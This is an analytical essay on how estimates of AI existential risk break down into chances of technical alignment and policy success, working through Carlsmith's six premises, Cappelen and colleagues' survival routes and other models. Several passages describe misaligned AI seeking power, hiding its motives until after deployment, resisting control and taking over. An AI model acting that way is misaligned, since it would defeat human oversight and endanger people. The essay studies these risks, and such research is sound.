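# How likely are technical alignment and AI policy to succeed? Subjective probabilities in the debate on existential risk

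## The two probabilities and how they bear on existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who work on the subject often state this risk as a single probability, P(doom), and their estimates vary enormously. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts them into groups ranging from "tractable" to "near-certain". Any such estimate depends on two other probabilities: the chance that technical work makes powerful AI systems safe, and the chance that laws, treaties, pauses or other collective decisions prevent a catastrophe.

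A person's P(doom) doesn't show how likely they think technical alignment or AI policy is to succeed. Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, both put the risk at 20%. Ruth expects engineers to learn how to build powerful AI systems that do no harm, but she expects little from governments. Omar thinks the engineers will probably fail, but he expects a worldwide ban before anyone builds a dangerous system. If treaty talks collapsed, Omar would have to raise his estimate steeply, while Ruth could leave hers nearly unchanged. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's best-known pessimists, objects in a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that people with the same numbers "may have wildly different models".

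### Terms

Technical success means that technical work makes powerful AI systems behave safely. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In the first, called alignment, extremely powerful systems exist but leave humanity alone because their goals give them no reason to destroy it. In the second, called oversight, some systems do aim to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. This definition of alignment is less demanding than the word suggests, since a system that cared only about obscure mathematics would meet it. Someone who takes "solving alignment" to mean building AI that shares human values has a harder task in mind and will tend to give it a lower probability.

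Policy succeeds when a collective decision prevents a catastrophe, so passing a measure is not enough. Cappelen and colleagues examine a ban on research into more powerful AI. They look ahead a few thousand years, so the ban has to hold for that long. A forecaster who asks only about this century could count a much shorter pause as success.

Existential catastrophe covers extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but sources draw the line in different places. Cappelen and colleagues include near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but allow people considerable freedom in their private lives. As they note, a stricter definition of doom lowers its probability, even when a person's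 expectations about the future stay the same.

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the event and the time limit vary by speaker. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several things the term can mean, including death from AI within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after someone builds superintelligence, assuming someone does. A comment under the post imagines two people who both think humanity will very likely lose power to AI. One says 90% because they count that loss as doom, while the other says 5% because they count only killing. *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, describes two people who give the same figure but fear different outcomes. One fears that AI will kill everyone for their atoms, and the other fears a slow loss of power in which nobody dies. Preventing these outcomes would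 take different measures.

All these figures are subjective probabilities, also called credences: numbers from 0 to 1 that state how strongly a person expects something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes this concept, an agent's degree of confidence, from the physical probability that a radium atom decays within a given time. A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the assumption that B has happened. The usual definition is a ratio:

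P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6. Given that it lands on an odd number, the probability of a 1 is 1/3.

### Four meanings of "policy works"

People use "the chance that policy works" for at least four different quantities.

One of them is the chance that the policy is adopted, meaning that a parliament passes the law or enough states sign the treaty. Public records can settle this if the question names the measure, but the measure can be unclear. Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction, and a comment under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* asks whether he means a United Nations treaty, a rule set by American regulators, or the conduct of the leading laboratories.

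Prevention is much harder than adoption. The chance that a measure works as prevention cannot exceed the chance that it is adopted, and may be far smaller, because the measure also has to cover the dangerous systems, outlast changes of government and restrain actors who would profit from ignoring it. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race in which each developer stands to gain a great deal and bears only part of the risk it creates. They take some encouragement from past accidents, such as the Hindenburg fire and the Three Mile Island meltdown, after which societies turned away from a technology, but note that none of these reactions has shaped a technology over a thousand years. Before the outcome is known, prevention is a matter of degree. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's question points out that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and asks whether he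 would settle for 50%, 10% or 1%.

A third quantity is the chance that policy prevents a catastrophe if technical work fails. Cappelen and colleagues show why this conditional probability matters using the example of a castaway whom two boat companies might rescue. If both send a boat, either company can claim that its boat would have been enough. But calculating the castaway's chance of rescue requires the probability that the second company sends a boat if the first does not. In a calculation that starts with technical work, policy corresponds to the second company.

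Finally, "works" may mean how much policy adds to the chance of survival. This is the probability that policy succeeds and technical work fails, because policy makes the difference only in those cases. A ban that would certainly hold adds almost nothing if technical work would succeed anyway.

The same distinctions apply to technical work. Researchers may find a method that makes AI systems safe, which corresponds to a policy being adopted, but a developer in a hurry may not use it. The method prevents a catastrophe only if it works on every system that could cause one. The probability that it does so if policy fails is again separate, because without rules developers would have to use the method voluntarily. How much technical work adds to the chance of survival depends on how likely policy is to be enough without it.

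### Two formulas and an example

If either kind of success is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and a catastrophe follows when both fail, then:

P(catastrophe) = P(technical failure) × P(policy failure | technical failure)

This is the ratio definition of conditional probability, rearranged. The second factor has to be the conditional one. The chance of survival follows from the addition rule, with T for technical success and the P inside the brackets for policy success:

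P(at least one succeeds) = P(T) + P(P) − P(both)

The subtraction avoids double-counting futures in which both succeed, since P(T) and P(P) each include them. Under the assumptions just stated, the two results sum to 1.

Here are Ruth's and Omar's views in full. All the numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work succeeds | 75% | 20% |
| Governments adopt a ban | 40% | 90% |
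| Policy succeeds | 20% | 70% |
| Both succeed | 15% | 10% |
| Policy succeeds if technical work fails | 20% | 75% |
| At least one succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 20% |
| What policy adds to survival | 5 points | 60 points |
| What technical work adds to survival | 60 points | 10 points |

Out of 100 imagined futures, Omar's column implies that technical work fails in 80. A ban prevents the catastrophe in 60 of those, and it happens in the other 20. Technical work succeeds in the remaining 20 futures, and in ten of these a ban would also have been enough by itself. He thinks governments would see less reason for a strict ban if the engineering were going well. Policy therefore succeeds in 70 futures, and by the addition rule humanity survives in 20 + 70 − 10 = 80. For Ruth the product is 0.25 × 0.80, which is also a 20% chance of catastrophe.

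Omar could truthfully answer the question "will policy work?" with 90%, 70%, 75% or 60 percentage points, depending on which of the four quantities he meant. Ruth's answers would be 40%, 20%, 20% and 5 points. In proportion, they differ most over what policy adds, where Omar's figure is twelve times Ruth's. This figure is also the closest to the practical question of where effort should go. The first formula gives the return on a little extra effort. If a campaign raised the chance that policy succeeds after technical failure by ten percentage points, overall risk would fall by 8 points on Omar's numbers (0.80 × 0.10) and by 2.5 points on Ruth's.

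*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, sums up the book's strategy as "ban or bust". Someone who holds that view puts the first factor, the probability of technical failure, close to 1, so their P(doom) is roughly the probability that no ban succeeds. The critique itself estimates a 2.6% probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone.

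Both assumptions behind the formulas are open to challenge. Technical success may not be enough, because an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still serve an owner who wants something terrible. The same critique gives a higher figure, about 8%, for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Defining technical success so that it also rules out misuse would save the formula, but success would then be harder to achieve and deserve a lower probability. The assumption that catastrophe follows if both alignment and policy fail is weak because something else might save humanity. Scientific barriers might keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues count as a separate route to survival. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who wrote a commentary on their paper, adds that many superhuman systems might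 hold one another in check without human control. If such routes have a real chance, multiplying only two probabilities overstates the risk.

### Risk if nobody tries, and risk given the effort one expects

A probability of catastrophe also depends on what the speaker assumes people will do about it. Omar's 20% includes the ban that he expects. If no government attempted anything and technical work went on as before, his figure would be 80%, the chance that technical work fails, and Ruth's would be 25%. So an interviewer who asked them for the risk "on the present course" might hear 20% from both, or 25% from Ruth and 80% from Omar, depending on whether they counted the government action they expect.

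The LessWrong post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread recommends separating the risk if developers build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. It does so because how hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it are fairly different questions. A commenter objects that developers will have other techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first number may greatly exceed the real risk, and that listeners will take it for a forecast anyway. The first number seems useful for finding where people disagree, but misleading as a prediction.

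"Nobody tries" is a vague baseline. Companies put some work into making their products behave because customers want products that work, and existing criminal law already forbids much of what a dangerous system might do. It is up to the person giving the probability to say whether this counts as trying. The ambiguity also affects the formula. AI that turned out safe without special work would have to count as a technical success, because otherwise the formula would treat the easiest case as a catastrophe.

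A related mistake is to confuse "nobody tries" with "whatever people try fails". In the table, policy fails in 30 of Omar's 100 futures, and 20 of those end in catastrophe, so his risk given that policy fails is about 67%, compared with 80% in the world without any attempt. His risk is lower when policy fails because he thinks policy fails more often in futures where the engineering has gone well. Someone who thought that a hard technical problem would also make policy more likely to fail would put the risk higher when policy fails than when nobody tries.

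Neither the baseline nor the all-things-considered figure is ideal for making decisions. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom conditional on a safety strategy may be more relevant, and Yudkowsky's list of complaints begins with a demand for "action-conditional doom". An all-things-considered estimate averages these conditional risks, weighted by how likely humanity is to follow each strategy. It can therefore change when the outlook for research or politics changes, even if nobody has learned anything new about how AI systems behave. Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar point about technical alignment alone in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They write that whether alignment is achievable at all remains an open question, and that the answer will depend greatly on what people do now, including how much they invest in safety research.

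### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers have studied these probabilities with formal models, surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, and some individuals have published their own estimates. Psychologists have also run experiments on how splitting or rewording a question changes people's answers. Few sources report the same people's answers to both the technical question and the policy question, so most comparisons between the two rely on answers from different groups. The Simon Fraser chart carries a warning that its estimates differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom.

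All of this evidence is indirect, because no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened and there is no class of similar past cases in which to count successes and failures. Forecasters can check only smaller things, such as whether a law passed or whether a safety method held up in a test. Ruth and Omar both obey the axioms of probability, but the axioms can't replace the missing data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they allow people to compute new probabilities from given ones but, apart from trivial cases, don't determine which ones to start with.

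## Models that split the risk into technical and political failures

Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, several researchers have used decomposition, which means breaking the risk into smaller events, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. This method could give separate probabilities for the success of technical work and of policy, but most models divide the risk differently. Of four that appeared between 2021 and 2026, only one has a separate term for collective action.

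### Six conditions for a catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Because power helps with almost any goal, he worries that such a system would try to gain and keep it if its objectives were faulty.

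His argument has six premises. He assigns each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six hold.

| Premise | What it mainly concerns | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | Progress in AI | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | Usefulness | 80% | 52% |
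| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | Technical difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failure: some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | Deployment | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | Society's correction | 40% | 5.4% |
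| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | A value judgment | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without meeting every premise. His estimate excludes the risk of people using AI to do harm, and a date later than 2070 would also raise the figure.

Carlsmith expects that it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But the technical premise concerns only how a system behaves in the circumstances it actually meets, and developers can limit its abilities and monitor it. He thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system might hide its motives until after deployment, but he regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that developers will be looking for. Policy also affects the technical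 premise, because the premise holds only if dangerous systems remain tempting to deploy, and he says that regulation, liability and public backlash would make a system whose safety is uncertain less attractive.

It matters more for high-impact failure. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake of that size. Carlsmith also expects smaller accidents to give some warning. But he notes that there are many developers, who differ widely in caution, and he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. He expects the less responsible developers to go ahead and the others to feel pressure to follow.

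Even then, society could recover. Companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and a frightening enough accident might lead to a worldwide ban on some systems. Carlsmith notes that countries have already held back from human cloning, and that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. This kind of correction could fail if AI abilities grew too quickly for people to learn from accidents, or if using safe methods made cautious developers fall behind. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years after deployment, until seeking power became worth the risk. Carlsmith thinks an adequate response would probably have to remove one of the underlying causes. One of these is the engineering problem itself, so if humanity avoids disempowerment, technical work could deserve some of the credit along with policy.

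If the alignment difficulty premise holds, the remaining premises multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. By Carlsmith's estimates, then, humanity has about a 75% chance of avoiding this catastrophe even if safe systems are much harder to build. This is the closest figure in his model to the probability that policy succeeds if technical work fails. It overstates that probability because it also includes cases where AI systems are too limited to do great damage, where ordinary commercial caution prevents the catastrophe, or where technical fixes arrive late.

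In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Doubling alignment difficulty from 40% to 80% would produce about 10.3%, and so would doubling disempowerment from 40% to 80%. The first change would mean that he had lost faith in the engineers, rather than in society's ability to correct their mistakes, as the second would. Either change could explain the new total, as could shorter timelines. He had also called the original numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind, and high-end inputs gave about 40%.

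### Where other forecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report in which the reviewers gave their own probabilities. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave one of the highest published totals, about 77%. He used three steps instead of six, so his estimate can be compared directly with the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
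| Such systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed, misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty is slightly lower here because this version doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems. Soares's total is about 17 times as high as Carlsmith's. They disagree most about what happens after developers deploy misaligned systems, where their estimates differ by a factor of nearly five, compared with 2.7 on technical difficulty and 1.3 on timelines. Soares expected civilization to respond so incompetently that people would fail at alignment even if it weren't very hard. He also thought useful warnings would be rare, because they would require an AI system that could do serious damage but was still weak enough for people to stop.

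Soares also objected to the argument's structure. He thought survival requires many things to go right, so listing conditions for catastrophe makes catastrophe look too unlikely. Carlsmith accepted that people may hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so that extra premises lower the overall probability. But he replied that a short argument can err in the other direction by hiding how many separate things must happen.

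In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reported that the forecasting company Good Judgment had put his premises to superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. According to Longterm Wiki's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, they gave 25% for alignment difficulty, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, and 35% for high-impact failure, compared with his 65%. The superforecasters' figures are second-hand, from a site that uses machine-written summaries, so they deserve less weight than Carlsmith's own. Using both in his six-step product and keeping his other four estimates would lower the risk from 5.1% to 1.7%.

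If the figures are right, the superforecasters differed from him by twice as many percentage points on damage after deployment as on technical difficulty. Soares also disagreed with him most about what follows deployment, but in the opposite direction. The dispute may be at least as much about how companies and governments will behave as about whether alignment is hard, which is how people usually describe it.

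### Four routes to survival

Carlsmith's appendix also reverses his argument so that each line describes a way to avoid catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues build their whole model from such routes. Besides alignment and oversight, they include technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and cultural plateau, in which a ban does. This is a "Swiss cheese" model, named after slices whose holes rarely line up, and catastrophe occurs only if every layer of protection fails. The model doesn't answer Soares's objection, because catastrophe still requires several things to happen together.

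Unlike Carlsmith, Cappelen and colleagues look ahead thousands of years, which makes most of the routes to survival harder. Some philosophers doubt that "superintelligence" makes sense, since intelligence may not be a single quantity. Other sceptics say that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues think these problems matter less over millennia than over decades. They also argue that AI needn't be superintelligent to be dangerous, because millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons might be dangerous enough. And once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next.

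To ban AI, governments would have to decide what to forbid. They could prohibit systems above some level of ability, but that line would be fuzzy. Prohibiting all machine learning, or even programming languages, would avoid this problem, but they would lose far more. Monitoring the specialized chips that large models need might make a narrower ban enforceable. Cappelen and colleagues see two obstacles besides the race between developers. There is no worldwide agreement that AI threatens human survival, and AI becomes harder to stop as people build it more deeply into their lives and economies.

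They describe several ways around these obstacles. People might be persuaded by argument, as they eventually were about slavery, or AI systems themselves might argue for a ban. Accidents could also lead to a ban, but they would have to be large enough to change minds, clearly the AI's fault, and hard to prevent by adjusting the system. The largest accidents are the least likely. Even great harm may not be enough. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and countries have not systematically banned the devices that cause it. Successful safety work may also prevent the accident that would have led to a ban.

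Alignment faces different difficulties, even in the undemanding sense used by Cappelen and colleagues. They argue that developers want AI workers that serve particular companies, and that those companies are in conflict with one another. This argument seems incomplete, since human employees also serve competing firms without threatening the species. Their argument about competition for resources and control is stronger. Almost any goal uses energy and materials, and a system with harmless goals may still resist people who try to control it. They also point to commercial pressure. If a company built an AI that flew off into space and left everyone in peace, the company would have nothing to sell and would try again. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Cappelen and colleagues think this makes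 models easier to use but offers no long-term protection against the destruction of humanity.

Their case against oversight is that small risks add up. Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. In an invented example, if AI had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 37% (0.999^1,000), and the chance of surviving three thousand would be about 5%.

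A defender of oversight could answer that the annual risk won't stay constant, because better AI will also help with safety. If the risk began at 0.1% and fell by 5% every year, the total over all time would be only about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the annual risk would fall so steadily. They expect new abilities to arrive before the safety methods that can handle them, producing repeated periods of danger. They also expect developers to use any improvement in safety to build more powerful systems. A model with one fixed number for oversight can't represent this disagreement over whether safety methods will eventually stay ahead of new abilities.

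The journal *Philosophy of AI* invited replies to the paper. Dung's suggestion that many AI systems might keep one another in check is a limiting case of oversight in this scheme, although no human oversees them. The authors raise the same objection to it, because such a balance would have to survive repeated changes in the systems' relative power.

### Five imaginary forecasters

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk for several imaginary people rather than commit to one probability for each route. Each number in the middle rows below is the chance that a route succeeds if all the routes above it have failed.

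| Route | Strong optimist | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Ban | 90% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 65.61% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% |

To find the risk, subtract each chance of success from 100% and multiply the results. For the alignment fan this is:

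0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.216

For the cultural plateau fan:

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.4788

Both results match the published ones. The names can be misleading, though, because someone who favours the ban route gives it only a 30% chance and thinks humanity's destruction is nearly as likely as its survival.

A few details in the paper are wrong, though they don't change the results for the five forecasters. The paper states that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction, 0.01% for the optimist and 65.61% for the pessimist. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34.39%, differ by a factor of about 2.9. The paper also reports a risk of roughly 24% to 81% for a hesitant pessimist who gives each route a 5% to 25% chance of success. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth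 power is 0.316. The table's caption multiplies the chances that the routes succeed, but the calculation needs the chances that they fail.

Cappelen and colleagues use the model to argue that the risk is at least about 5%. If the two plateau routes together have an 80% chance, powerful AI appears in the other 20% of futures, and alignment and oversight together must succeed in at least three-quarters of those to keep the total risk at 5% or less. The arithmetic is correct, but whether three-quarters is too optimistic depends on their objections to each route, which the model can't test. The result also depends on which routes are included. If the moderate optimist added a fifth route with a 50% chance, such as something nobody has thought of yet, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for an "other" category and see no obvious reason why it would vindicate the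 strong optimist. That seems fair, but the category could still bring a moderate optimist's estimate below 5%.

### How much of survival belongs to each route

The alignment fan expects humanity to survive in 78.4% of futures. Working down the table divides this total into credited shares, the parts assigned to each route to survival. Scientific barriers save humanity in 10% of futures. A ban saves it in 20% of the remaining 90%, or 18% of all futures. Alignment succeeds in half of the remaining 72%, adding 36 points, and oversight adds 14.4. Technical work, meaning alignment and oversight together, therefore has a credited share of 50.4 points, compared with 18 for the ban.

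Those shares depend on the order of counting. In many futures a ban might hold and AI might also have been easy to align, and the model assigns those futures to whichever route comes first. Changing the order requires a looser definition of alignment, because the paper's definition applies only if powerful systems exist, so alignment can't succeed in a world with a working ban. Cappelen and colleagues mention an alternative, under which alignment succeeds if powerful systems would be easy to align once built. Under that definition, and if the success of one route doesn't change the chance of another, the alignment fan's shares are as follows, with the cultural plateau fan's for comparison.

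| Outcome | Alignment fan, ban counted first | Alignment fan, alignment counted first | Cultural plateau fan, ban counted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Ban | 18 | 9 | 28.5 |
| Alignment | 36 | 45 | 13.3 |
| Oversight | 14.4 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Humanity destroyed | 21.6 | 21.6 | 47.9 |

In both of the alignment fan's columns, scientific barriers come before the other routes and oversight comes last. Counting alignment before the ban cuts the ban's share in half, from 18 points to 9, although the probability estimates are the same and the risk is still 21.6%. The ban's share would be 20 points if it came before every other route and 5.4 if it came after them all. Someone could quote any of these numbers as "the contribution of policy".

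Without any chance of a ban, the alignment fan's risk would be 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 27%. The chance of a ban lowers this by 5.4 points, which is the amount that policy adds to survival in the sense used for Ruth and Omar.

Funders and campaigners also need to know the marginal effect, which is how much a little extra effort on one route would change the overall risk. Raising the ban's chance from 20% to 21% would lower the alignment fan's risk by 0.27 percentage points. One more point on alignment would lower it by 0.43, and one more on oversight by 0.36. If the routes are independent, these results don't depend on the order in which the routes are counted. An extra point lowers risk most on the route that a person already considers most likely to succeed, so the cultural plateau fan's risk would fall more from a point on the ban (0.68) than from a point on alignment (0.60). This doesn't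 settle where money should go, because an extra point may be much cheaper to obtain on a neglected route.

Credited shares can also be calculated from Carlsmith's six premises in their original order. The dangerous systems never become possible in 35% of futures, and nobody has strong reasons to build them in another 13%. In 31.2%, safe systems are not much harder to build. People avoid a trillion-dollar failure in 7.3%, and recover from one before losing power in 8.1%. Technical ease therefore gets about twice the combined share of avoiding and recovering from failure, but it comes earlier in the argument, so this comparison has the same weakness. These shares also aren't directly comparable with the alignment fan's, because Carlsmith gives his own opinions about the period to 2070, while the alignment fan is an invented person with opinions about the next few thousand years.

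### Models without a separate place for policy

Growiec and Prettner, the economists who wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, offer a shorter formula. Their main interest is in how much risk society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth, but to study this they need a probability of doom. In the version of April 2026, they build it from four events:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
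- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals at that point conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI whose goals start out well aligned can't correct them when circumstances change.

There are two ways for things to end badly. An AI with bad goals may take over, or one with good goals may take over and later go wrong without being able to correct itself. Adding the two gives:

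p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The formula includes the factor (1 − p₃) because the second path begins only if the AI's goals were good at the start. Growiec and Prettner apply the formula to nine scenarios, such as "Nothing Ever Changes" and "Grok Will Know Better". Three of them are enough to show how the formula works. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
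|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% |

In the agnostic scenario, the path through bad goals has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The path through good goals that later fail adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, for a total of 18.75%. In "Machines of Loving Grace", the two paths have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.105, for a total of 19.5%. Both totals match the published figures after rounding.

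The two scenarios produce nearly the same risk from very different expectations. The agnostic gives a 50% chance that transformative AI does not arrive within the period. In the other scenario it certainly arrives, but there is a 70% chance that people keep control of the important decisions. The total for "Aligned ASI Possible" is 47.88% before rounding, which happens to equal the cultural plateau fan's risk exactly, although the two calculations use different events and time horizons.

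For eight of the nine scenarios, Growiec and Prettner list a well-known person with a similar published estimate. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears beside "Radically Agnostic", and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei beside "Machines of Loving Grace". For the ninth, "Nothing Ever Changes", they list superforecasters as a group. Growiec and Prettner warn against reading the rows as these people's views, because they chose p₁ to p₄ themselves as illustrations and know of no study that has elicited the four values from experts. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report estimated related events, but not these. The table shows that a given total is possible under certain assumptions, but provides no evidence that anyone holds those assumptions.

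The larger difficulty in comparing technical work with policy is that policy has no term of its own. Transformative AI might fail to arrive because the science is too hard or because governments ban it, and p₁ combines both possibilities. In "Aligned ASI Possible", the chance that it doesn't arrive is 30%. If that is all due to scientific barriers, the collapse of treaty talks leaves the risk at 48%, but if it is all due to an expected ban, the collapse raises p₁ to 1 and the risk to 68%. Users could distinguish the two cases by splitting p₁ into the chance that the science works and the chance that, if it does, no ban holds.

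A similar mixture affects p₂. People might keep control of important decisions because the law requires it, because technical safeguards work, or because they prefer to. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats human control as fragile, since companies that leave decisions to AI would outcompete those that wait for humans. It also expects an AI takeover to be irreversible, so its model, unlike Carlsmith's, has no later stage at which society could recover. But it counts a takeover by an AI with good and correctable goals as the best possible outcome, whereas Carlsmith gives a 95% probability that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of humanity would be a catastrophe. Part of any difference between their totals would therefore come from different ideas of a good future.

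Misalignment, p₃, is the most clearly technical term, but it sets a high standard for alignment, requiring the AI's goals to be fully compatible with human welfare. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and ignored humanity would count as misaligned here, though Cappelen and colleagues would count it as aligned. A probability from one model therefore needs adjusting before it can be used in the other.

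The most recent of the four models leaves all the values to its users. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes an online tool that he and other participants built at AI Safety Camp 2026, a programme for collaborative research. Users choose a danger, such as human extinction or the release of a bioweapon, and a period, such as 30 years. They then divide the possible futures into branches and say how likely the danger is in each. If A stands for the futures in which AI makes the danger worse, the calculation at the first branch is:

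P(danger) = P(A) × P(danger | A) + P(not A) × P(danger | not A)

The tool repeats this calculation further down the tree. Futures in which AI makes things worse divide into those where a single AI causes most of the danger and those where many do. The single-AI futures divide according to whether the system has an internal model of the danger it causes. A system without one might be a simple missile detector that a nuclear power trusts to decide whether to retaliate. Futures where the system has such a model divide one last time, according to whether it expects the danger to happen. The project's members say building the tree made them take more seriously the possibility that a powerful, well-meaning AI makes a terrible mistake.

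The map is useful for finding disagreements. One function calculates the marginal effect of each value, or how strongly the final probability responds to a small change in it. Another compares two people's estimates. In Herrington's example, one person puts the risk from multiple AI systems at 10% and the other at 15%. Adopting the higher figure would raise the first person's total by only 2.2 percentage points, because this person gives futures with multiple AI systems a 44% probability. Users can enter ranges instead of single numbers. The tool also comes with estimates of prominent people's views, but an AI system inferred these from public statements, and the people have not endorsed them.

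The standard tree has no branch for alignment or policy. Herrington and his colleagues wanted a structure that people with any view of AI could accept, so they included only divisions that everyone can treat as mathematical statements. Some readers thought this left out what matters. One asked for questions about whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take the risk of extinction seriously. Another wrote that a sufficiently strong treaty and the difficulty of alignment affect their own estimate most, and that what an AI believes about the danger hardly seems relevant. Ruth and Omar could enter identical values at every branch, and the comparison function would show no disagreement, even though she is relying on the engineers and he is relying on a ban.

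## How technical and policy success depend on each other

Cappelen and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities, so their arithmetic holds whether or not the routes to survival affect one another. Errors arise when someone combines probabilities from separate sources. Suppose engineers in a survey give technical work a 50% chance of success, and a panel of political forecasters gives policy 20%. Multiplying the two chances of failure, 0.50 × 0.80, produces a 40% risk of catastrophe. But the forecasters estimated the chance that policy fails overall, while the formula requires the chance that policy fails if technical work fails.

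The product is correct if the two outcomes are independent, meaning that policy has the same chance of success whether or not technical work succeeds. Out of 100 imagined futures, independence gives:

| | Policy succeeds | Policy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work succeeds | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Technical work fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The survey and the panel supplied only the totals. Other sets of inner numbers fit the same totals equally well:

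| | Strongest negative correlation | Moderate negative | Independent | Moderate positive | Strongest positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Only technical work succeeds | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Only policy succeeds | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither succeeds (catastrophe) | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Chance of policy success if technical work fails | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
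| Correlation coefficient | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If technical alignment succeeds in 50 of 100 futures and policy succeeds in 20, the risk is the share of futures in which both fail. By the addition rule, that is 100 − 50 − 20, plus the number of futures in which both succeed. This number can range from 0 to 20, so the risk can range from 30% to 50%. With the strongest positive correlation, policy succeeds only in futures where technical alignment also succeeds, so it adds nothing to survival, even if the forecasters' 20% was accurate.

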